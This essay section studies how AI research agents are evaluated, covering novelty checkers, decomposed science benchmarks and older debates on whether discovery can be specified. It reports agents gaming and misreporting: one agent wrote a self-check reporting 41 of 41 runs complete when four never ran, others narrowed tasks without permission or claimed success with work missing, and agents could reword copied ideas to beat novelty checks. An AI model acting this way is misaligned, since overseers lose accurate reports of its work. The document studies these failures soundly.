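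Thirty-two cases are too few to settle much. The checker got 26 right (81%), and its nearest rivals got 25 (78%). The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 65% to 91%, so the checker could be barely better than always answering "novel", which would score 59%. The two experts also co-wrote the study, and they had labelled both the test ideas and the examples in the checker's prompt. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given their system an advantage.

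The same two experts agreed slightly more when the question was narrower. Their kappa was 0.64 when they sorted ideas into three categories using their general knowledge. For a second set of ideas, they used two categories and compared each idea only with the ten papers in front of them, and their kappa was 0.68. This second task tested whether an idea differed from those papers, not whether it was new to science.

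Finding the right paper is also the main difficulty in detecting copied ideas. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers. Two language models recognised about 89% of the copies when given each one with its source. When the models had to find the source themselves with an academic search engine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 51.3% and GPT-4o 68.5%. The plagiarism service Turnitin detected none of the 36 copies it checked.

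Searching for related papers does not help newer judges much. In tests by Sternlicht and colleagues, related papers improved accuracy by at most 16 points and made some judges less accurate. One judge correctly rated a combination of two concepts as novel, but rejected it as a combination of existing ingredients when given separate papers about each concept.

Sternlicht and colleagues also tested the checker by Shahid and colleagues and found that a simple prompt did better at a fraction of the cost. Different definitions of novelty may explain part of the gap in performance. The checker counts an idea as novel if it differs from earlier papers in one respect, while in the new test an idea had to be original enough for a leading conference.

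### Papers published after a cutoff

Evaluators can use publication dates instead of asking people for labels. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 95 papers from after March 2026, too recent to be in their judge's training data. They disguised each paper as a new proposal in four ways, from a simple change of voice to a complete restructuring. They then ran every novelty check twice on each of the 380 proposals. In the first run, the check had access to at most 20 earlier works, including the original paper, so the correct result was to reject the proposal. In the second run, the team removed the original, so the correct result was to pass it.

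The team also collected 400 AI-generated ideas. None of an idea's contributions appeared in the earlier papers, but at least one appeared in papers published after the cutoff. These ideas should also pass a good check.

| Novelty check | Disguised papers rejected | Still rejected without the original | Later-realised ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter from the 2024 study of AI ideas | 380 of 380 | 359 of 380 | 96.0% |
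| The AI Scientist, first version | 380 of 380 | 91 of 380 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 of 380 | 31 of 380 | 3.8% |
| AutoResearchClaw (word matching) | 85 of 380 | 0 of 380 | 0.0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 of 380 | 18 of 380 | 1.5% |

The first filter caught every copy only because it rejected almost everything. Gupta and Pruthi report that in its original setting it removed only about 1% of the proposals that reached it. The audit used a newer model and replaced the search engine with a fixed set of papers, and evidently such changes can turn a very lenient check into a very strict one.

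ClaimNov is the team's own system. It divides a proposal into two or three claims, each about a problem, a method, a resource or a result, and finds the most similar claims in earlier papers. A language model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 0 to 1. The system sorts these ratings from highest to lowest and gives each half the weight of the one before:

coverage = (e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

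With only three matches, rated 1, 0.5 and 0, the claim's coverage would be 1.25 / 1.75 = 0.71 and its novelty 0.29. A stronger language model then judges the whole proposal based on all the claims and their matches.

A mechanical rule worked badly for this decision. It rejected every proposal with a central claim that was already known, which caught all 380 copies but also 56.8% of the ideas that were later realised. Most good research repeats something, so one known claim is a poor reason to reject a proposal.

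ClaimNov is worse at finding the specific paper that undermines a claim. In 160 cases, a conference reviewer had named an earlier paper that contained one of the contributions. ClaimNov ranked that paper first in 21% of cases, while a simple comparison of the whole texts did so in 37%. The team also didn't test a search of the full literature. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote and judged the disguises and the ideas.

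Later publication is stronger evidence than a rating, but it favours ideas that the field was already close to. An idea that is ten years early will match nothing published in the next few months. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study called HindSight, which found that the more novel a language model rated an idea, the less likely the idea was to match later research. The model's ratings may have been wrong, or the unusual ideas may not have had time to catch on.

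A new idea has no citations yet, so a grader who wants to use them has to predict them. AI Idea Bench, which scores ideas from language models, comes close to this. It splits an idea into steps, finds papers related to each step, and calculates a score from their citation counts, adjusted for age. The benchmark treats the score as a sign that the idea is feasible. But as Zhang and colleagues object in their survey of tests for research agents, the score measures the influence of the related papers. A pointless variation on a famous method would score well. Even accurate citation predictions would measure attention, which also depends on a field's size and fashions.

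### Novelty and whether the idea works

MLRC-Bench, the set of seven machine-learning competitions, offers a direct comparison between novelty ratings and results. A language model rated how innovative the agents' methods were, and the benchmark measured how well the methods worked. According to the survey, the Spearman correlation between the two was −0.06. This statistic compares two rankings, with 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and 0 for no relationship:

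ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's positions in the two rankings. A value of −0.06 means that the novelty ratings did not help predict which methods would perform well. Zhang and colleagues, who built the benchmark, call this a misalignment.

Novelty ratings can be correct even if they don't correlate with performance. Suppose a perfect judge ranks four methods from least to most novel, and their performance ranks, in the same order, are 2, 4, 1 and 3. The differences are 1, 2, 2 and 1, so Σd² = 10 and the rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 60/60 = 0. The judge ranked novelty correctly, but the more novel methods did not tend to perform better than the less novel ones. Checking the ratings would require comparing them with an independent measure of novelty.

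Carrying out an idea can also change how novel it looks. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to turn ideas from the 2024 study into short papers. Each researcher chose a topic, received a random idea on it, and spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out. Of the 43 ideas, 24 came from the agent and 19 from people. New reviewers then judged the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

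| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' novelty scores fell by 1.05 points and the human ideas' by 0.01. After the experiments, the human ideas scored slightly higher on every measure, but with only 43 projects, these differences were not statistically significant when each idea counted once. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that they were worse than the human ideas.

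One possible reason is that reviewers of a proposal tend to assume it will work. Si and colleagues found that reviewers of the finished projects looked much more closely at the results, the choice of comparisons and the amount of computing required. Changes made to the projects along the way explain little of the drop. In six AI projects, the researchers replaced a planned study of human judgments with automatic scoring, but excluding those six projects did not change the conclusions.

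The ideas came from a 2024 model and were only about prompting, so the size of the drop may not apply to current agents. The difference between judging a plan and judging a result will probably last longer, because it depends on what reviewers can see.

### When agents aim for a high novelty score

Novelty scores already influence which ideas agents pursue, and Liu and colleagues suggest using a check like theirs as a reward in training. Goodhart's law then applies, since an agent can raise its score without having better ideas, either by renaming the parts of a known method or by combining things that nobody has combined because there is no reason to.

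A copied idea is more likely to pass a novelty check if an agent can submit it repeatedly. Suppose an agent rewords the same copied idea five times and submits each version to a check that catches 51.3% of copies, the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a search engine. If the verdicts were independent, the chance of at least one version passing would be 1 − 0.513⁵, or 96%. At ClaimNov's catch rate of about 97% on disguised papers, the chance would be 16%. ClaimNov's catch rate was measured with the original paper already in a small collection, so it would probably be lower in a search of the whole literature.

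Even with a better search, an agent could still propose ideas that are new but pointless. Zhao and colleagues compared proposals from several systems and found that GPT-5.5's looked very novel but were of much lower quality, a pattern they call "novel-but-empty". Language models judged the proposals, so the finding is only suggestive, but it illustrates why a training reward for novelty needs a separate check that the idea is worth pursuing.

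One response is to grade novelty only after the results exist. Reviewers then have a definite method to compare with earlier work, and an agent can't earn credit for a promising description alone. The main objection is cost. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, which came to about $2,660 in labour for the average idea, before computing and reviews. Agents can now run many experiments themselves, which lowers the cost, but an agent with thousands of ideas still has to choose which ones to try.

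A successful experiment doesn't show whether someone has already done it, but a literature search can, before any money is spent. It makes sense to search first, reject only ideas that closely match a specific paper, and judge how much the rest contribute once there are results. A reader of the search report can then open the paper it names and check the match, which isn't possible with a novelty score of 6 out of 10.

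## Does completing the parts amount to doing the research?

Rubrics, staged pipelines and claim-by-claim novelty checks all depend on decomposition, which means splitting a research goal into smaller tasks that an agent can do or a grader can mark separately. These tasks are easier to check than the goal. But an agent can complete most of them without completing the project, and whoever chose them may already have done part of the research.

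### Who makes the split

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is a set of programming problems that scientists contributed from their own research. The scientists divided each problem into parts, each a function with specified inputs and outputs. A model solves a problem only if every part passes its tests. In the standard setting, it also has to build on its own earlier code, so one mistake can make later parts fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the 2024 tests, solved 26.0% of the parts but only 3 of the 65 whole problems (4.6%).

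The 65 problems contain 288 parts, about 4.4 each. If every problem had that many parts and each part had an independent 26% chance of success, the model would solve 0.26^4.4, or roughly 0.3%, of the problems. It solved about 17 times as many, which suggests that a model that can do one part of a problem is more likely to be able to do the others.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that every problem has the same number of parts, though. Across SciCode, the median problem has three parts and the longest has 15. If half the problems had two parts and half had seven, the average would be about the same, but a model that succeeded on each part independently would solve 3.4% of them. For this reason, and because only three problems were solved, the 2024 result is weak evidence of clustering.

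Scores are now far higher, partly because models have improved and partly because errors in the benchmark have been fixed. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) found 192 defects in the test problems that made the scorer reject correct answers. One reference answer had a sign error, and some tests demanded more precision than ordinary computer arithmetic provides. They dropped one problem that had no unique answer and corrected the defects they had found in the others. Since one failed part fails the whole problem, the defects had lowered whole-problem scores the most. The repairs raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 58.2% to 98.3% on parts and from 23.4% to 92.2% on whole problems. Epoch AI publishes SciCode scores only for parts, so its figures don't show the change in whole-problem scores.

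Sol's scores come from a version in which scientists also explain the theory behind each part. GPT-5.5 solved 90.6% of whole problems with these explanations and 65.6% without them. In a problem about trapped nanoparticles, three models that lacked the explanation derived incompatible sets of equations. In another, the problem stated an unusual formulation, and all three models replaced it with the textbook one without saying so. This harder version still gives models the parts into which experts divided each problem, so it doesn't test planning.

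### From single steps to whole projects

A step can also look complete when it isn't. For *ScienceAgentBench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) took 102 data-analysis tasks from 44 published papers. They argued that agents should succeed at single tasks before anyone claims they can automate whole projects. They scored each program on whether it ran and saved its output, and on whether the output met a scientific criterion, such as a minimum test-set accuracy for a model that predicts drug toxicity.

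Zhang and colleagues cite results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, counting the best of its three attempts at each task. Its programs ran on 92.2% of the tasks but met the criterion on only 32.4%, so about two thirds of the programs that ran gave inadequate results. These scores are now out of date, but current models still fail many tasks drawn from scientists' own workflows, such as those in Terminal-Bench's science collection.

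*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) tests both single research skills, such as finding papers and running code, and end-to-end projects. For a project, the agent receives a hypothesis, the variables, the comparisons to make and the measurements to take, and has to design the software, run the experiments and write a report. The best agents completed up to about 70% of the steps. If each project had ten steps and each step succeeded independently, agents would fully complete 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of projects. The best end-to-end agent fully completed 1%.

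The leading result is now much better. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro that met 416 of 507 requirements on the harder of AstaBench's two sets of projects. It met every requirement in 4 of the 40 projects, compared with one for the best agents of 2025.

| Test and system | Parts passed | Average parts per task | Whole tasks expected if parts were independent | Whole tasks passed |
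|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.0% | 4.4 | 0.3% | 4.6% |
| SciCode-Verified without explanations, GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.5 | 42% | 65.6% |
| SciCode-Verified with explanations, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 4.5 | 93% | 92.2% |
| AstaBench, best agent of 2025 | About 70% | About 10 | 3% | 1% |
| AstaBench hard projects, Qiushi Engine | 82.1% | 12.7 | 8% | 10% |

The expected figures again assume that all tasks in a set have equal length. GPT-5.5's result is still good evidence that failures cluster. Its 50 failed parts were all in 22 problems, and no mix of problems with one to 15 parts would give more than 63% if the failures were independent. Sol had only five failed parts, each in a different problem.

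Qiushi Engine's result is close to what we would expect if failing one requirement did not affect the chance of failing another. On that assumption, an agent would have to meet about 95% of the requirements to complete half of these projects and about 99% to complete nine in ten, so small gains in reliability would greatly increase the number of finished projects.

However, the missing requirements were often ones that researchers use to find out whether a result is real. Qiushi Engine left out repeated runs or statistical tests in 16 of the 40 projects, and ablations or similar analyses in 8. These steps usually come late, so they are the first to be dropped when time runs short.

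A project can meet every requirement and still fail to answer its question. In one of the four projects where Qiushi Engine got a perfect score, the agent had to test whether a new way of selecting background knowledge helps a model recognise emotions in dialogue. Across repeated runs, the new model's F1 score ranged from 0.000 to 0.066 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent reported the variation as a real sensitivity to the random seed, and the project passed all 12 rubric items. But a model that barely works can't show whether the selection method helps, and most researchers would have looked for a fault in the set-up before drawing conclusions.

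### What agents do with evidence

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied how agents reach their answers, using more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains. They arranged the tasks as graphs of dependent subtasks. In a task on predicting the properties of materials, for example, the agent retrieves data, prepares them, trains a model and evaluates it, with each subtask using the output of the previous one. These graphs have no loops, so the agent does not return to the data after a surprising evaluation.

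The researchers also assessed the reasoning in a sample of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgment, an update of a belief or a commitment to an answer. It then linked related steps to form a graph, for example by marking where evidence contradicted a hypothesis. On 25 runs that people also labelled, the model agreed with them 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. A program then searched the graphs for patterns.

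| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| It gathered evidence and did not use it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis without designing a test | 53% |
| It revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| It tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

In one run, an agent had to identify a molecule from its spectra. The structure it proposed should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from three. The agent noted the mismatch and submitted the structure anyway.

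Some of these percentages are less worrying than they look. An agent whose first idea is correct has no belief to revise, and much of the output in a routine workflow needs no response. Agents left evidence unused most often in workflow tasks (82%), where the best agents came close to full marks when they had detailed guidance. The rate was 60% in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, but unused evidence matters more there. Even the best agent scored below 60% on the broadest versions of two such tasks.

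Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the opening steps of a successful run and let them continue. In workflow tasks, one or two good steps were enough to improve the results. When the task was to identify unknown ions, work out molecular structures or plan chemical syntheses, agents improved only when they received almost the entire solution. A good start therefore doesn't help much if the hard part is deciding what each new result means.

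The three models in the study were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all now far behind the leading models. Stronger models retrieved better information and made fewer mistakes, but reasoned in a similar pattern. Results from only three models are weak evidence about what later ones do.

### Open problems from working scientists

A newer test uses current models and questions nobody has answered. For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. One was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. The scientists chose the direction and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. The agents saw these conditions and the original paper, code and data, and had to plan and carry out the study. They had no time limit, and the team restarted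 them up to five times if they stopped before judging their work complete.

Nine agents produced 135 papers, and none met all the conditions. In 114 of them, the judge found at least one breach of research integrity, most often a mismatch between the paper and its code. Only one paper had no such breaches and included all the required files and records, but it did not meet the scientist's conditions for success.

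The pass rule was very strict. One failed condition was enough to reject a paper, so grading errors would compound. If a paper met all 60 of its conditions and the judge had an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing each one, the paper would pass only 0.98⁶⁰, or 30%, of the time. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 83.6% of the conditions specific to each project, so the count of zero passes out of 135 leaves out a lot of good work. But strictness alone doesn't explain the result. When the scientists read a sample of the papers without knowing which agent wrote them, the automated verdicts matched all 41 of their judgments about whether the work had achieved its goal.

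Lee and colleagues then read the records of 64 submissions and found three recurring behaviours. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently. In 34, it noticed that it had missed a requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of going back to fix it. In 21, it narrowed the task without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison. Agents in the shadow evaluations also backtracked too little.

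The lenient checks could look thorough. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of mathematical function at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. The model then wrote a checker that took the list of expected runs from the same program, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned experiments had never started. Comparing the runs with the original plan would have caught the error.

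GPT-5.6 Sol's new method beat the baseline in one test but did worse on the full dataset and on all three materials meant to show whether it transferred. After many attempts to improve the method, Sol acknowledged these failures and wrote the paper. Acknowledging them was honest, and stopping can be right when an idea has failed. But the task was to find a method that worked, and Sol did not start again with another approach.

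### What falls between the parts

Deciding how to divide the goal into parts is the first of these jobs, and often the least visible in a score. To test how much noise an algorithm tolerates, someone has to decide which kinds of noise to study, what counts as failure, and which experiments would distinguish a real limit from poor tuning. If the specification leaves out an important comparison, the agent can complete every listed experiment and still not answer the question.

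Information about uncertainty can also be lost between subtasks. Suppose one subtask is to estimate a particle's radius to within 10%, and the next is to calculate the particle's volume from that estimate. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so a radius that is 10% too large makes the volume 33% too large. Both subtasks pass, the first because the estimate is within tolerance and the second because the arithmetic is correct. If only the number is passed on, without a margin of error, nothing in the second subtask indicates that the answer could be off by a third.

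Going back to an earlier step is valuable because failures multiply along a chain. Suppose each step succeeds with probability s. If it fails, the agent notices with probability d and repeats the step once, with the same chance of success. The success rate of the step becomes:

s + (1 − s) × d × s

If an agent has a 70% chance of success on each attempt at a step (s = 0.7) and never notices its failures, it completes a ten-step project 3% of the time. If it notices 30% of its failures and retries those steps once, the rate rises to 7%, and if it notices 90%, to 31%. The calculation assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first, which is optimistic when the agent has misunderstood the problem. Still, it shows why lenient checking does so much damage, since an agent that catches most of its mistakes can finish about ten times as many projects without being any better at the individual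 steps.

Agents must also decide when to stop. *BABA-Bench* (2026) measures this decision directly, though it tests agents on helping patients with complicated cases, not on research. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 71% ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work was still open. Of the final summaries that clearly claimed success, 32% came from runs that had missed a required outcome. Stopping is harder to judge in research because there is no list for checking whether the evidence is sufficient. More time alone doesn't help either. In *Into the Unknown*, an agent's longer runs met no greater share of the conditions than its shorter ones.

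Even a good list of conditions leaves out some of what scientists value. Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to compare the agents' papers with their own in quality and impact. The rubrics covered about three quarters of the resulting criticisms, and on those the automated judge's verdicts matched the scientists' only 64% of the time. In one case the judge gave a paper credit for comparing its method with several earlier ones, but the scientist objected that the comparisons didn't explain why the new method took the form it did.

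### Can these skills become tasks too?

A developer could reply that planning, checking and backtracking are ordinary skills that improve with each model, and that people can build tasks to train them. *Into the Unknown* offers some support, because it includes successive models from the same companies. For each model, the table shows how many of 15 papers met at least 90% of each kind of condition.

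| Kind of condition | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research integrity | 0 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Complete files and records | 0 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Scientist's conditions for success | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Both newer models are clearly better at honest reporting and at delivering everything the task requires. Progress on the scientific conditions is less consistent. Opus went from no papers to three, while OpenAI's models went from three to four. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its lead over the other models should be read with some caution.

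The study by Ríos-García and colleagues also supports the reply. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation in success that their statistical model explained, compared with 1.5% for the choice of agent software. If the weakness lies mainly in the AI models, better training could correct it. The researchers suggest training models on their tasks and scoring the reasoning as well as the answer.

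If training rewarded every step that a grader labels as a change of belief, an agent could learn to announce changes of mind that affect nothing. Tasks with misleading early evidence would be safer, because only an agent that revises its view would reach the right answer. Developers could train backtracking similarly, by planting a fault in an early stage and scoring whether the agent finds it and redoes the work that depends on it. An agent trained this way might still search too little for faults in real projects, where nobody knows whether there are any.

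Planning can also be made into a task. A benchmark could give some agents the experts' breakdown of the problem and others only the overall problem, then compare how often each group reaches the correct final result. *BABA-Bench* includes an experiment like this, in which some agents receive a verified route through the case, and its results suggest that planning is the main difficulty. Running the same comparison on SciCode would show how much of the score depends on the scientists' plan. The comparison requires a final result that someone can check without knowing the route, which is available for SciCode's problems but not for many open research questions.

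## Can discovery be specified in advance?

A task specification fixes the question, and how the answer will be checked, before an agent starts work. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades about whether discoveries can be specified this way. Some hold that scientists recognise good problems and good answers in ways nobody can write down. Others hold that discovery is a kind of problem solving, which a program can do once it has data and a test. Both positions predate language models, but results from the second half of 2026 are directly relevant to them.

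### Knowledge that scientists can't write down

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Polanyi argued that research depends on such tacit knowledge. He started from a paradox in Plato's *Meno*, in which someone who knows what they are looking for has no problem to solve, and someone who doesn't know can't expect to find it. Since scientists do find things, Polanyi concluded that they must sense a hidden pattern before they can state it. His example was the followers of Copernicus, who insisted for about 140 years before Newton's physics settled the matter that the Earth really moves around the Sun.

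If Polanyi was right, a specification leaves out an essential part of research. An expert can list steps, tolerances and acceptable methods, but can't write down the sense of which unexplained facts are worth a year's work.

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) leaves more room for specification. Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time on puzzles set by a paradigm, meaning the theories, methods and model solutions that their field shares. The paradigm gives them reason to believe a puzzle has a solution, and rules for what counts as one. Measuring a known constant more precisely is a puzzle in this sense and would make a good benchmark task, whereas finding a cure for cancer isn't a puzzle because a cure may not exist.

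A change of paradigm could not be specified in advance, because it changes the standards for judging answers. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. They also thought all metals contained phlogiston, which explained why metals resemble one another. Lavoisier's oxygen theory won even though it could not explain this resemblance. If phlogiston chemists had written a rubric for theories of burning, his theory would have lost points for leaving the resemblance unexplained.

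### When the goal misleads the search

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman object to ambitious objectives even when everyone agrees on what success would be, because the steps towards a major invention often look nothing like it. The first electronic computers used vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed for radio and telephone signals. A sponsor who wanted a computer in 1900 and funded only work that resembled one would have ignored vacuum tubes.

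Their best-known evidence is an experiment with simulated robots, which Lehman and Stanley published in 2011. A program evolves the neural networks that steer the robots through a maze. In the ordinary version, robots that finish closer to the goal have more descendants. In the other version, called novelty search, the program ignores the goal and favours robots that finish somewhere new. It measures novelty as the average distance from a robot's final position to the k nearest final positions of other robots, past and present:

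novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

Suppose the goal is just behind a wall. Robot A drives straight at it and gets stuck in a dead end 2 metres away. Robot B takes a corridor that leads away from the goal and stops 9 metres from it. A search guided by distance to the goal ranks A higher, although the corridor is the only way through. With k = 3, a robot's novelty is its average distance from the three nearest robots. Many robots have already entered the dead end, and the nearest three stopped 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres from A, so A's novelty is 0.2. The three nearest to B are 3, 4 and 5 metres away, so B's novelty is 4. Novelty search therefore ranks B higher, and B's descendants can explore the rest of the corridor.

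In the harder of two mazes, the search guided by distance to the goal succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, and novelty search succeeded in 39. Choosing parents at random succeeded in 4, so guiding the search by distance did not help.

The experiment has limits, some of which Lehman and Stanley pointed out. When they opened the outer wall of a maze, novelty search lost its advantage because robots could keep finding new places to end up in the empty space outside. People also chose final position as the measure of novelty. And the run still ended when a robot reached the goal, which remained a good test of success even though distance to the goal was a bad guide for the search.

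### Discovery as problem solving

Herbert Simon, who had described how well-structured problems differ from ill-structured ones, was also the leading defender of the view that programs can make discoveries. In a 1976 note on the *Meno* paradox, he argued that a searcher needs only a test for recognising the answer. For example, a person can search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes by testing candidates, even though no such number is known.

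Simon worked with Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow on programs that rediscovered scientific laws, which they described in *Scientific Discovery* (1987). The best known is BACON, which looks for patterns in tables of numbers. Its main rules are simple:

1. If a quantity stays constant, propose it as a law.
2. If two quantities rise together, calculate their ratio.
3. If one rises while the other falls, calculate their product.

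Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance from the Sun (D) to the time it takes to go around (P). With distances measured relative to the Earth's and times in years, the calculation looks like this:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
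| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so BACON calculates D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies them and gets D³/P², which is constant. These three steps produce Kepler's third law without using any knowledge of astronomy.

Critics replied that people had done the hard part by giving the program two relevant columns of accurate numbers. A 1990 experiment supports both sides. Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 students the same kind of data without saying what the numbers measured, and four found the law. Finding the formula therefore takes no special genius, but Kepler published the law ten years after his first two, which suggests that much of his difficulty was deciding what to compare.

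Another program in the book, STAHL, works out what substances are made of. It reproduced the conclusion that charcoal contains phlogiston, but the description of burning it was given already listed phlogiston as a product. Langley and colleagues argued that choosing problems and inventing new concepts are problem solving too, but their programs offered much less evidence for that part of their claim.

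### Mathematics has a nearly complete check

Mathematics suits Simon's view better than any other field, because a researcher can state precisely what the agent must prove and a proof checker such as Lean can verify the proof.

AI has been very successful under these conditions. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for one year was four. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of these problems, on 20 November. AI systems do more than search for counterexamples, which made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

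Three days after the Riemann proof, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect every point in a network using links with the lowest total weight. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the best earlier method without random choices took time proportional to the network's size multiplied by a function that grows extremely slowly. That function stays below 5 for any network anyone could build, so the improvement has little practical value, but researchers had wanted a strictly linear-time method for decades. Khanna and colleagues wrote that the model GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then verified and simplified the proof.

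A proof checker also differs from the objective that misled the robots. It gives no credit for a promising partial proof, so it can't draw the search into a dead end, but it can't guide the search either. The models have to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. That weakens Polanyi's argument, at least for mathematics, because the specification doesn't need to contain a mathematician's tacit knowledge if the model has learned something that serves the same purpose.

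Frequent failure is also acceptable when solutions are easy to check. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October, after giving a model about 4,000 open problems. The model fully solved 63% of these 372, or about 6% of all the problems it attempted. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. If the failures cost about the same, the total was between $0.4 million and $4 million.

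### What the formal statement leaves out

Someone still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, Torres (2026) reports a mismatch between the theorem in the text of OpenAI's November paper on matrix multiplication and its Lean version.

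Stating a problem precisely can be hard, even when the problem is old. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of questions, some ambiguous. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Thomas Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each ambiguous question before adding it to his list. Left to Solve, a website that gives open problems to people's AI agents, lists 57,410 problems, but only 1,939 (3.4%) are already stated in Lean.

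A certificate also doesn't make anyone understand the proof. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof has a Lean certificate, but Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for most of her career, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Mathematicians have since started a joint project to extract a readable argument from the formal proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Torres says nobody yet understands. Polanyi held that explicit knowledge is useful only to someone who has a tacit grasp of it. If the goal included understanding, the specification "a proof that Lean accepts" covered only part of it.

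*Galactus the Devourer* (Recht, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Applied mathematicians build a formal model to solve a practical problem, the model generates puzzles of its own, and later researchers solve the puzzles and forget the problem. Recht's example is the theory of efficient algorithms. In 1965, Jack Edmonds found a fast way to pair up points in a network, but he had no definition of "efficient" to explain why it was good, so he had to add a digression to his paper saying what he meant. Writing the specification was itself an important discovery in this case, because definitions like this later made it possible to state many of the problems that AI is now solving.

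### Has AI posed the questions?

People posed all of these famous problems, and usually knew why the answers would matter. In 2009, for example, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that a certain type of polynomial always has at least one influential variable. They had proved that the conjecture, if true, would rule out a large class of speed-ups by quantum computers. An AI proved the conjecture 17 years later, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*.

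People can pose a question and still not expect the answer. The work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n to some power ω, and computer scientists have wanted to know ω since the late 1960s. Many experts were confident that it was 2. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved it is exactly 9/4. OpenAI and Anthropic have also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many other results about which problems are hard. Kuhn thought that paradigms eventually fall because of unexpected results from ordinary puzzle solving, so even fully specified tasks can change what a field believes.

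There is also good evidence that AI can create new concepts while solving a problem. Moshkovitz described the error-correcting code at the centre of the Unique Games proof as completely new and "bizarre". Other proofs use human inventions in unexpected places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised one of his own techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

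*Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) describes agents that went somewhat further. They worked in the Station, a simulated research community with no central coordinator, and chose their own directions. Twelve of their problems came from AlphaEvolve's catalogue. The agents produced new results on five problems, and theorems explaining why some of their constructions worked. This is a kind of theory building, although the starting problems still came from people.

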